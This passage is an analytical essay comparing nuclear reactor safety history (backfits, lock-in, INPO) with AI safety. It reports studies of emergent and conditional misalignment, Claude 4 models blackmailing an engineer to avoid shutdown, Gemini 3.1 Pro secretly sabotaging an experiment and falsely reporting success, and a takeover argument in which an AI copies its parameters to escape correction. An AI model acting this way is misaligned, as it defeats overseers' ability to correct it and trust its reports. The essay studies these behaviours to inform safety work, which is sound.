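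Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. One possible chokepoint is the computing power needed to run the largest models, since a copy is of little use without powerful chips. An article in Tech Policy Press opposes banning open models but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. Developers can't recall a model once it is published, so they would have to do most of that work beforehand.

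Theft has much the same result. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, and some of Fable's extra safeguards are separate programs that check requests and answers, so someone who copied only the parameters would get the model without those programs. The public knows which open-weight models are in circulation, but it might not learn that a stolen copy existed.

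### Undoing the harm

Radioactive contamination fades at a rate that nobody can change. Caesium-137, one of the main long-lived contaminants from a reactor accident, loses half its radioactivity every 30 years, so the share left after *t* years is

2^(−*t*/30).

About 40 percent of the caesium released at Chernobyl in 1986 still exists, and a tenth will remain a century after the accident. Workers can scrape up contaminated soil, but they then have to store it. Contamination that stays inside a plant is easier to deal with. At Three Mile Island, workers finished removing most of the damaged fuel in 1990 and the clean-up cost about $1 billion, but the owner never ran the reactor again.

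The harm an AI system does varies much more in how far it can be undone. A customer can restore deleted files if there is a backup, and a bank can sometimes reverse a payment. A leaked medical record is in one way worse than caesium, because it does not decay and anyone can copy it. By the time a public site removed the malicious package that Mythos 5 had uploaded, 15 real systems had run it. OpenAI gave users a better model by reversing the GPT-4o update, but it could not take back what the faulty version had told people who were angry or in distress.

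Fast withdrawal limits future harm, but only once somebody has noticed the problem. If a faulty model causes *r* harmful incidents a day, and its developer takes *D* days to notice and *W* days to withdraw it, the total is about

*r*(*D* + *W*).

Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police. A model that caused ten incidents a day and went unnoticed for that long would cause 720 incidents before anyone acted. Withdrawing it within an hour of detection, instead of a day, would prevent fewer than ten more. Even a fast off switch is therefore much less valuable when detection is slow.

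Developers can keep more harm reversible by limiting what an AI agent may do alone. For example, an agent can move files to a holding folder instead of deleting them, or delay payments by a day so that someone can cancel them. These safeguards make agents slower and less convenient, and customers may switch the safeguards off. They are still an advantage over reactors, whose operators cannot delay fallout after a release.

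### How one reactor design took over

Early decisions about reactors have lasted for decades. Oyster Creek, the plant that began the rush of orders in 1963, ran until 2018. Nine Mile Point 1 in New York, which entered service in December 1969, has run for more than 50 years. Reactors only partly fit the economist Kenneth Arrow's claim that new equipment contains the knowledge available when it is built and that later learning cannot make it more efficient. Benson found that existing plants improved greatly with practice, but the owners were improving the operation of designs that engineers had largely settled in the 1960s.

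The choice of light water reactors has lasted even longer than the individual plants. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the early years of civilian nuclear power. Britain and France built gas-cooled reactors that used graphite to slow the neutrons. Canada used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and absorbs fewer neutrons than ordinary water. But light water reactors came to dominate the world market, and they still dominated new construction after Chernobyl.

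Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, explains the dominance of light water reactors as technological lock-in, in which an early lead grows too large for even better rivals to overcome. The US Navy gave light water reactors their head start by developing them for submarines. The first commercial plant, Shippingport, grew out of the navy's programme, and the Atomic Energy Commission had wanted to do more research before building it. By the end of 1960 the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building another 33. This work gave Westinghouse and General Electric experience before a large civilian market existed.

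The theory comes from models like one by the economist Brian Arthur. In a simple version, a buyer values a design for its own merits, plus an amount *r* for every unit already built, because experience makes later units cheaper and more reliable. Let *n*₁ be the number of units of the leading design and *n*₂ the number of its rival. A buyer who considers the rival better by an amount *d* will still choose the leader if

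*r*(*n*₁ − *n*₂) > *d*.

Once the lead is that large, even buyers who prefer the rival add to it, and it keeps growing.

Martin Zimmerman, an economist whom Cowan cites, estimated that completing one nuclear plant cut the cost of future plants by 12 percent, and that completing a second cut it by another 4 percent. If these savings applied only to plants of the same design, a buyer would expect to pay about 15 percent less for the third unit than for the first (0.88 × 0.96 ≈ 0.845). To win that order, a new rival design's first unit would have to cost over 15 percent less than the established design's first unit did.

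The scale-up strengthened the effect, because manufacturers won orders by promising that the next, larger generation would be much cheaper. Cowan notes that the average reactor ordered in 1968 was to produce 926 MWe, more than four times as much as any light water reactor that had run for a year. The rush of American orders also encouraged European countries to give up their gas-cooled designs, which in turn made American utilities more confident in light water.

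It is less clear whether light water was the wrong choice. Cowan treats it as inferior and points out that heavy water reactors had better operating records. Light water looks much better in a comparison of national averages, mainly because Belgium and Sweden ran their plants so well, but it still comes second. Buyers in the 1950s had no such records. In a survey from that decade, the estimated cost of power ranged from 6.4 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour for a boiling water reactor to 10.3 for one with sodium and graphite, with a caution that even this difference might lie within the margin of error. People could have found the best design only by building and running several types for years. Utilities made that comparison much less likely by ordering so many large light water reactors so early.

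### Leaving a path in AI

AI hardware commits its owners for much less time than a reactor does. Companies replace their chips after a few years, and a customer can often switch to another company's model by changing some software and testing the result. In June 2026 Anthropic's other models kept working, so its customers did not even have to change supplier. Giving up AI altogether is harder. A firm that has given its junior staff's work to models may have few experienced people left after five years to take that work back, and training a skilled engineer or auditor takes years.

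The June withdrawal may slow this kind of dependence, at least outside the United States. A technology industry source told Axios that foreign customers would hesitate to commit to American AI if they thought the government could disable it (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). The administration had still not published its framework for AI models in mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026), which makes it harder for customers to judge what might happen next. Some may choose open-weight models instead because no government can disable them remotely, but that also means nobody could withdraw them if they proved dangerous.

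AI may also be locked in to one approach. Nearly all frontier developers train large neural networks on similar chips, and their tools, data centres and staff are suited to that approach. A different method that was easier to understand or control would start without these advantages. By Arthur's reasoning, it could lose even if it were better in the long run. But AI developers can try a new method on a small scale for far less than the price of a reactor, and AI agents can now do some of the research. The present approach is therefore probably easier to leave than light water was in 1970, although every large investment in it makes leaving harder.

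### A failure that nobody could correct

In each of these cases, people were still free to decide what to do next. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a sufficiently capable AI system could take away that freedom, so that trial and error would end with the first serious failure. Their argument depends on five premises:

1. Companies will eventually build a system that plans and acts far better than people do.
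2. Training like today's will give it goals that its developers did not intend.
3. Shutdown or alteration would interfere with almost any goal, so the system will try to prevent both.
4. It will succeed, for instance by copying its parameters to computers outside its developer's control.
5. Tests on weaker systems will not reveal the problem in time, because those systems could not have escaped correction whatever their goals were.

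Kraus reports that they compare the task to cybersecurity, where a defence must hold against every strange case an opponent might find, and here the opponent might be the AI itself.

The danger grows with the number of mistakes that developers need to learn from. If each serious failure has a chance *u* of being impossible to correct, the chance of getting through *k* of them is

(1 − *u*)^*k*.

If ten such failures occur, the chance of recovering from all of them is 90 percent when *u* is 1 percent, 35 percent when *u* is 10 percent, and about 1 in 1,000 when *u* is one half. For power reactors, *u* has been effectively zero, because even after the worst accidents people could shut down other plants and change later ones.

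Kraus expects society to have warning. Before anyone builds such a system, weaker AI may cause visible trouble, such as deepfake scams or bioterrorism, and public alarm could lead to regulation. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that "[h]umanity isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus thinks assessing that claim would take a book of its own. Responses to nuclear incidents have varied. The industry did little about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, but regulators changed a great deal after Three Mile Island.

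The most useful warning for developers would be a model that tried to avoid correction and failed. Weak models might try clumsily and often, which would give people time to respond. A more capable model might recognise that an attempt would fail and wait, so the first attempt anyone saw could have a good chance of success. Premise 5 therefore depends partly on how long models can make such attempts without being able to judge when they will work.

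The reply that capability grows by steps also applies to *u*, because developers would then encounter most kinds of failure while *u* is still small. Kraus suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares may instead expect a sudden jump, like the one from chimpanzee to human intelligence once brains had grown several times larger. They also doubt that AI can do the research needed to make its successors safe. They think a system able to find the solution by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell which of its proposals were right. Kraus admits that today's chatbots make things up and have alignment problems, but finds it hard to rule out that their near successors could help with this research.

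Another objection to premise 4 is that intelligence isn't the same as power. As Kraus notes, AI companies can make it harder for a model to steal its own parameters, biology laboratories can tighten their security, and cheap models can read a more capable one's memory and messages for signs of scheming. Billions of other AI agents might also oppose a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to collude with one another instead. Vaid's experiments on cheating suggest that whether agents collude may depend on the model.

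Nuclear history contains no failure of this kind, so it can't settle the dispute. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* acknowledges the difference. If some unknown effect had made Fermi's pile run out of control, the result would have been a "Chicago Exclusion Zone", a disaster for the city but not for the species, and the war may have justified that risk. The orders of 1979 do suggest one precaution that makes sense whichever side is right. The NRC could shut reactors down because they stayed where they were built. To keep the ability to shut a model down, an AI developer has to prevent both thieves and the model itself from moving the parameters off the developer's servers.

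## Repairing systems already in service

Withdrawing a faulty system also ends the useful work it was doing, so owners usually try to repair it first. A retrofit is a change that makes a system safer after it has entered service. Nuclear regulators call it a backfit when they require it of a plant that already has a licence or is under construction. A retrofit works only if five conditions hold:

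1. People understand the fault well enough to know what has to change.
2. A remedy exists.
3. Someone can install it in every unit that has the fault.
4. Someone can check that it works.
5. It does not create a worse fault.

Reactor owners struggled most with installing repairs. AI developers can install a repair in hours, but they often have trouble explaining why it works and checking how far its effects extend.

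### Running plants while studying their faults

The AEC's advisory committee on reactor safety kept a list of generic issues, unresolved safety questions common to more than one plant. According to the NRC, a plant could keep running while staff studied an issue, as long as the issue did not seem to pose an undue risk to the public. Some studies took a very long time. If a study did not settle the concern, the agency could order backfits, which are changes to existing plants.

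| Safety question | Early warning | Main decision | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fire disables several safety systems | Cable fire at San Onofre, 1968 | Rule of 1980 | 12 |
| Control rods fail to enter the core automatically | Event at an Idaho test reactor, 1969 | Rule of 1984 | 15 |
| A plant loses all alternating-current power | Staff list it as a generic issue, 1975 | Rule of 1988 | 13 |
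| Debris clogs the drains that feed emergency pumps | NRC names it an unresolved issue, 1979 | Options approved for the last plants, 2012 | 33 |

In June 1980, 76 control rods failed to go in fully. At the time, the NRC and the manufacturers were still arguing about whether such a failure was likely enough to matter.

The Humboldt Bay plant in California, a small boiling water reactor that entered commercial service in 1963, needed an unusual number of repairs. By 1976 regulators had required 22 upgrades for generic issues and 42 for problems specific to its design, so other owners could learn very little from about two thirds of the work. The plant shut down in July 1976 for refuelling and earthquake strengthening, according to the NRC, and never restarted. By December 1980 its owner expected the remaining backfits to make a restart uneconomical, and in 1983 it decided to retire the plant.

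Indian Point 1, near New York, closed on 31 October 1974 after 12 years of commercial operation because its emergency core cooling did not meet regulations, according to the NRC's *Indian Point* page. The obstacle to fixing it was probably expense more than engineering. The necessary changes are often described as impracticable, but in November 1979 the owner told the NRC that it had still not decided whether to install a system that complied.

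### One repair, many designs

Custom designs made backfits much more expensive. Suppose that working out a repair costs *E* and installing it in one plant costs *I*. For *N* identical plants, the total is

*E* + *NI*,

but if every plant needs its own version, the total is

*N*(*E* + *I*).

Suppose a repair costs $10 million to engineer and $2 million to install at each plant. Repairing 50 plants costs $110 million if the same engineering works for all of them, and $600 million if each plant needs its own. France, which had one utility and a fleet of nearly identical plants, was close to the first case, while the United States was closer to the second.

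The backup water supply to the steam generators was a typical problem. The Reactor Safety Study had shown that this system mattered more than regulators had thought. But when the NRC looked for a common remedy, it found that some plants had a single pump, some shared equipment between reactors, and only some had both electric and steam-driven pumps. No simple repair suited them all, so the staff eventually proposed a common target of less than one failure in 10,000 demands, and owners made different changes to reach it.

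Some repairs needed no new equipment. In 1977 the NRC began comparing ten older plants with then-current standards, and it resolved many of the differences by changing operating and emergency procedures. Owners later used risk assessments to look for weaknesses in their plants and chose more than 500 improvements, about half of them changes to procedures and training.

### When a repair is worth requiring

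Owners complained that many backfits were expensive and had uncertain benefits. In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule, revised in 1988, that normally required its staff to show that a backfit would substantially increase safety and that the increase justified the cost. The NRC did not consider cost if a plant needed the change to meet the legal minimum for safety.

To compare the two sides, analysts put a value on the radiation that people would avoid. They measured it in person-rem, the total dose added up over everyone exposed. If a repair lowers the yearly chance of an accident by Δ*f*, the accident would cause a total dose *D*, the plant has *T* years left, and society would pay *V* to avoid one person-rem, the benefit is roughly

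Δ*f* × *D* × *T* × *V*.

If a repair reduces the yearly chance of an accident by 2.6 in 100,000, the accident would cause 5 million person-rem, and each person-rem avoided is valued at $1,000, the benefit over 25 years of remaining plant life is about $3.3 million. With only five years left, the benefit falls to $650,000, so a repair may be worth requiring at a new plant but not at an old one.

Because this method relies on risk estimates, an analyst who leaves out an important path to an accident will undervalue the repair that blocks it. Analysts can also leave out other benefits of a repair. When the commissioners asked what the 1988 power-loss rule had cost per person-rem avoided, NRC staff (1997) warned that their estimate was probably too high because it counted only some of the benefits.

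### A repair that engineers could explain

The station blackout rule covered the loss of both the power grid and a plant's own emergency generators. NRC research found that a plant lost grid power about once every ten years on average, and that power returned within three hours nine times out of ten. Each plant therefore had to show that it could keep its core cool without alternating current for a set period, in practice four or eight hours. Owners also had to keep their diesel generators reliable enough to start at least 19 times out of 20.

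Engineers could explain why each change would help. Larger batteries kept instruments working longer, and larger tanks supplied more water to steam-driven pumps. The grid would usually be back before either ran out. Some owners also bought extra generators. The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Station Blackout Rule* (2003) found that the programme cost about four times as much as the agency had estimated, and that these generators accounted for three quarters of the cost. Owners apparently thought the extra generators were worth the money because a spare gave them more freedom in running the plant.

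The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated that the repair lowered the rate of core damage by 3.2 per 100,000 reactor-years, slightly more than the 2.6 it had expected. For 100 reactors, that is one fewer damaged core in about 300 years, so nobody could check the repair by counting accidents. The agency instead checked parts whose role it understood. Before the rule, 11 of 78 plants surveyed had emergency diesel generators with an average reliability below 95 percent, and afterwards 3 of 102 did. A later NRC study of 103 plants also found a lower blackout risk than earlier estimates, partly because the diesels had improved.

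Even this check was imperfect. At two plants, the owners' estimates of generator reliability differed greatly from those NRC analysts obtained from running the generators under load and from real emergencies. The agency concluded that its routine tests might not detect the main causes of failure in actual use. The repair also covered only the blackout its designers had in mind. In 2011, several reactors at Fukushima lost power at once, for far longer than eight hours. American regulators then ordered plants to prepare for a much longer loss of power affecting every reactor on a site.

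### Nuclear repairs that went wrong

Engineers did not always understand a fault as well as they thought. After a pipe break, emergency pumps reuse the water that collects in drains at the bottom of the containment building. In 1985, after full-scale tests, the NRC decided that clogged drains did not justify a backfit at every plant. In 1992, a valve opened by accident at the Barsebäck plant in Sweden, and the escaping steam and water tore off insulation, which then blocked the pumps' strainers.

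American owners of boiling water reactors responded by fitting much larger strainers. When owners of pressurized water reactors later did the same, further tests showed that even a little debris could obstruct the flow, and that the result depended on the order in which different kinds of debris arrived. Some owners opposed more extensive changes because the workers making them would receive radiation doses without a matching gain in safety.

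Fire protection went through a similar correction. The 1980 rule generally required 20 feet between the cables of systems that backed each other up. Experiments at Sandia National Laboratory later showed that this distance was not enough without other protection.

A repair can also harm safety indirectly. Maintenance makes a pump more reliable, but the pump cannot be used in an accident while it is disassembled. Longstreth and colleagues report a 1981 survey in which plant operators said that the stream of new orders and reporting duties distracted them from running their plants safely. The operators had an obvious interest in saying so, but control room staff do have limited attention.

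### Repairing what surrounds a model

AI developers have four main ways to repair a model in service. They can train it further, filter its inputs and outputs, limit what it can access, or replace it with a new model.

Filters and access limits are the AI repairs most like nuclear backfits. Because a filter is separate from the model, developers can install and test it without altering the model, but the fault remains in the model. The British government's July 2026 test exposed harmful behaviour partly because testers had switched some filters off. Attackers can also find ways past filters. In February 2026 AISI described an automated way to produce prompts that get around the safeguards of the best-defended systems. Stricter filters can also block more harmless requests, as Anthropic found with the one it added to Fable 5.

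Limits on access can work even if nobody knows why a model misbehaves. An agent without a payment tool cannot make a payment, whatever its reasons for trying. But the limit must actually be in place, which it was not in Anthropic's misconfigured tests.

None of this helps much with open-weight models, because users can remove filters and ignore new versions. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI tested this on models of proteins in October 2026 and found that it was effective and selective but might not survive further training.

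### Training that spreads

Further training can change a model more than developers intend. Adding a diesel generator to a reactor doesn't alter its fuel, but further training alters parameters that the model uses for many kinds of work. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further) on a small set of examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and gave no warning. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

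The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the original experiment used 6,000 examples and produced misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on a broader set of 48 fixed in advance. The broad effect largely disappeared when the requests instead asked for insecure code for a security course. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would write such code unasked.

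Later work comes closer to a causal explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of activation patterns that were in the model before fine-tuning and were involved in the misalignment caused by four unrelated kinds of bad training data. When the researchers removed these patterns from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell from 27.7 percent to zero. When they added the patterns to a model that had received no bad training, misalignment rose to as much as 45.4 percent. The researchers could both prevent the effect and produce it, which is much closer to an engineer's understanding of a fault than a better test score would be. But they had created the fault themselves and knew which data caused it, while a developer investigating strange behaviour in a commercial model usually has to discover both.

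In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning helped to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a version of the model that learned the narrow task equally well with less broad misalignment, but found no strong examples.

Researchers also have to measure more than one behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open-weight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets and found that two models with the same overall misalignment rate can misbehave in quite different ways. A repair that halves the rate might therefore remove a mild fault and leave a dangerous one.

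### Repairs that hide the fault

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested three repairs for emergent misalignment, and each looked successful on the usual questions. The first was to mix ordinary helpful conversations into the insecure code used for training. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time, even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the training examples. But when the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as Python code, a model trained on only 20 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22 percent of the time.

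A developer could easily miss such a fault. Suppose one real prompt in 1,000 resembles the bad training data closely enough to trigger it, and the model then misbehaves 22 percent of the time. In a test of 1,000 typical prompts, the developer has about an 80 percent chance of seeing no failures.

They then trained a misaligned model on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. This worked better, but with the coding instruction the model still gave misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time, about ten times the rate without it.

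The third repair was inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look requested, so the model is less likely to make it a habit. Anthropic has used it to train its own models. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on harmless personal facts that happened to match Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31 percent of answers to prompts in the training format. Most inoculated versions almost never did. But when the researchers repeated the inoculating instruction in the prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100 percent. Even an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character could trigger the behaviour.

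These experiments were small and artificial, and the repairs reduced misbehaviour in most situations. The results mainly show that a repaired model can pass its tests and still misbehave. The models passed because the tests did not resemble the data that had caused the problem, and in a commercial model nobody may know which data that was.

### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

Anthropic met a related problem in its commercial Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in simulated office scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe the search for a repair in *Teaching Claude Why*. The table gives the average rate of harmful actions in three such scenarios after they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of material.

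| Added training | Approximate size | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice examples gave the most encouraging result. They were unlike the tests because a person faced the dilemma and the model had no tools. The model therefore could not have passed just by recognising a familiar scene. The model trained on them also did better than the others on a broader set of alignment tests, so narrow training can evidently spread good behaviour as well as bad. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained directly on scenarios like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved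 in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

They also found that a likely cause was Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of conversations without tools. When the model had to act on its own, it seems to have relied on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In support of this, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and training on stories about well-behaved AIs improved its behaviour. An engineer who doubles the size of a water tank can calculate how much longer the water will last, but a developer cannot use this explanation to predict how many training examples would be enough or which other situations the repair will cover.

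### Waiting for the next model

Replacing a model can remove faults that developers could not train out of the old one, but the new model may have faults of its own. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic had made substantial progress in reducing blackmail. The researchers searched newer models from several companies for other failures and found four kinds, including secret sabotage and helping a user conceal fraud.

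In one simulation, an agent working for an AI laboratory had objected to an experiment that the laboratory was about to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported that everything had gone as planned. Ten of the other 11 models never interfered secretly, but many interfered openly, and newer versions did not consistently do so less often. Claude Opus 4.5 interfered openly in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5.

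Twenty runs are too few to rank the models, and the researchers designed the scenario partly by trying it on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its runs that it might be in a test. Still, a customer waiting for the next version to fix a particular fault has no guarantee that it will.

### The price of instant installation

AI developers can install a repair far more cheaply than reactor owners could. In the formula for identical plants, *I* is close to zero for a hosted model, because one change on the developer's servers reaches every user within hours. Finding the repair still takes time. Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025 and says its models' alignment improved substantially starting with Opus 4.5, which it released that November.

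Fast installation also spreads mistakes, such as the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. Nuclear repairs went in plant by plant, which gave engineers some chance to learn from the early ones. When the NRC adopted a maintenance rule in 1991, it gave owners five years to comply and tried the rule at nine plants first. An AI developer can do something similar in days by giving a repaired model to a small share of users and comparing their results with everyone else's. This trial would catch common side effects, but it could miss a fault that appears only with unusual prompts, just as the earlier tests did.

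## Industry bodies and regulators that pool experience

Plant owners can learn from a fault at another plant only if they hear about it, and before 1979 they often did not. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, relief valves had failed in eleven other instances before the one at Three Mile Island stuck open. The industry had no dependable way to share that experience. Utilities created one after the accident, and some people now want AI companies to do the same.

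### How INPO works

The President's Commission on the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Two months later, in December 1979, utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit body. Its first chief executive was a retired admiral from the nuclear navy, which had a very good safety record. Utility executives sit on its board, and each utility pays according to how many reactors it owns. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling later described INPO in detail as a possible model for oil companies. By the commission's count, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites in about 2010.

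INPO inspects each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third of them are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third come from other utilities for that inspection only. The team studies the plant's data for two weeks, spends two weeks on site, and takes another week or two to write and review its report. Inspectors watch operators handle emergencies on a simulator and, where possible, watch the plant start up or shut down. They avoid checklists, because a plant can follow every rule and still be badly run. INPO's chief executive James Ellis said in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* that about 13,000 people had taken part in these reviews by 2010. Visiting inspectors also took good ideas home to their own plants.

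Each site receives a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and shows them every site's grade. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, slightly more got a 2, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4. The chief executive of a site with a 4 has to explain the grade to the others on the spot. A 5 triggers a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. At the conference-wide dinner, INPO names only the plants with the top grade.

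INPO also reviews each utility's training programmes every two years and posts lessons from its inspections on a private website, with plant names removed. Managers can speak frankly because the public never sees the results, but this also means the public can't check whether a plant deserves its grade.

The grades affect what owners pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company that the owners run jointly, covers damage to their plants and losses when a plant can't produce power. Its staff are allowed to read the grades at INPO's office, and it charges less for sites with good grades. No owner had tried to leave INPO, and one that left would have to arrange equivalent oversight and would risk losing its cover.

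Membership probably makes financial sense anyway. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 per reactor. An INPO executive said in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, E&E News, 2026) that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Allowing for inflation, INPO would pay for itself if it prevented one shutdown per reactor every seven to ten years.

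### The regulator on site

INPO's inspectors visit a plant for two weeks every two years, while the NRC's resident inspectors are there day to day. The NRC started stationing inspectors at plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after Three Mile Island, so that each plant had at least two who lived nearby and worked only there. They can watch a pump test, read the night shift's log or walk into the control room unannounced. The NRC moves them to another site after several years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

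The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how INPO and the NRC depended on each other. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The owner's responses did not satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and more critical letters. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner proposed a recovery plan, a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO had found the problems more than two years before the shutdown but could not make the owner fix them. After 1988, other utilities took INPO's warnings much more seriously.

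### How much INPO improved safety

Reactors ran far better after INPO was established. In the 1980s a typical American reactor produced about 63 percent of its maximum output, and by 2010 it produced about 91 percent. Automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor each year to none at the average reactor, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell by a factor of six. These figures come from Ellis's testimony to the oil spill commission.

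It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every utility joined, so there are no similar plants outside INPO for comparison. The NRC imposed many new rules in the same years, operators gained experience, and owners began using risk assessments to find weak points. From the 1990s, competitive electricity markets rewarded owners for keeping their plants running. Some troubled plants closed, which raised the average without improving any other plant. Camacho cites a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, but any such estimate has to separate INPO's influence from these other changes.

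A plant can also produce more power without becoming less likely to melt down. Corrosion in the Davis-Besse reactor's lid went undiscovered until 2002, despite INPO's visits and the NRC's resident inspectors. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised both bodies for inspecting some plants too leniently, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

Operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) after the 1986 Chernobyl accident as a worldwide version of INPO. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences judges that WANO has little real authority and mainly shares information, which is necessary but not enough. In the United States, insurers and investors use INPO's grades, so a bad grade costs a company money. WANO had no equivalent incentive. The two bodies work in very different countries, so comparing them can't measure the value of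 sanctions, but it does suggest that circulating reports is easier than getting operators to act on them.

### Hostages of each other

In *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book on the industry after the Three Mile Island accident, Rees argues that utilities accepted intrusive inspections from one another because they shared a threat. Another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every plant in the country, so each owner had a reason to care about the worst-run one. Officials told Rees that each utility had behaved like an island before the accident.

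Two other conditions helped. Most utilities then had a regional monopoly, so a company lost no customers by teaching another to run its reactor better. And a company that ignored its peers would sooner or later have to deal with the NRC, which could close its plant.

The lack of competition may have mattered more for founding INPO than for keeping it going. Many states opened their electricity markets starting in the late 1990s, and some plant owners now compete to sell power, yet every American utility with a nuclear plant is still a member. However, all plants produce the same electricity, and owners keep few secrets about how to make it.

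President Donald Trump wanted some of the companies in the Department of Energy's pilot programme for advanced reactors to sustain a chain reaction by 4 July 2026. In April, Camacho found that only one of the nine participating companies, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join within the year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully before the company knew how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. Several other companies gave no clear answer.

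All three conditions were weaker for these companies. They compete for investors and customers, and their designs are among their main assets. Most have never built a reactor, so they have not seen INPO's methods save them money. The NRC was also planning to inspect existing plants less, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, justified this partly by the industry's strong safety culture. That reasoning is somewhat circular, because INPO's influence has always depended partly on the NRC and may weaken if the NRC inspects less.

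Still, the count of nine makes INPO's position look worse than it was. Its supplier programme had 11 members, including newcomers such as TerraPower and X-energy, and it had signed confidentiality agreements with another seven companies. A company that has only a design also has less to gain from a body built around operating large plants. INPO's position will be easier to judge once these companies have reactors running.

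### The case for an INPO for AI

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October 2026 opinion article for Live Science, Bhardwaj applies Rees's idea to AI. Bhardwaj argues that the largest AI companies increasingly understand that they are hostages of one another, and that they should regulate themselves before they lose credibility and face legal consequences. Bhardwaj still considers government regulation essential, but argues that companies can act sooner and that the nuclear industry offers a blueprint.

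Bhardwaj uses the word "hostages" for two different pressures. One is the shared reputation that held INPO together, since a disaster at one company could bring restrictions on all of them. The other is the race between companies, in which one firm's reckless release pushes its rivals to follow. Utilities felt very little pressure of this second kind, because a badly run reactor in Pennsylvania gave a utility in Ohio no reason to run its own badly. AI companies have a reason to police each other because they share a reputation, but the race also encourages them to copy each other's haste.

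Competition also makes it costly to share what a company knows. Imagine that a company could warn a rival about a danger. Let Δ*p* be the amount by which the warning lowers the rival's chance of a disaster, *L* the loss that the disaster would cause the company giving the warning, and *c* the value of any secrets it gives away. If it considers only its own interests, it will give the warning when

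Δ*p* × *L* > *c*.

If a warning cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point, and the accident would cost the company giving the warning $10 billion, the warning is worth $100 million to that company. A utility that explained how to handle a stuck valve gave away almost nothing of commercial value. An AI company that fully explains why its model misbehaved might reveal how it trains its models or what an unreleased one can do. If giving away that knowledge would cost the company $300 million, more than the warning is worth to it, the company has a reason to stay quiet.

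*L* is uncertain too. When the US government ordered two Anthropic models out of service in June 2026, the order applied only to that company, and its competitors could have gained customers. A disaster that killed many people would probably hurt the whole industry, but companies may not believe this until one happens. The utilities founded INPO only after an accident.

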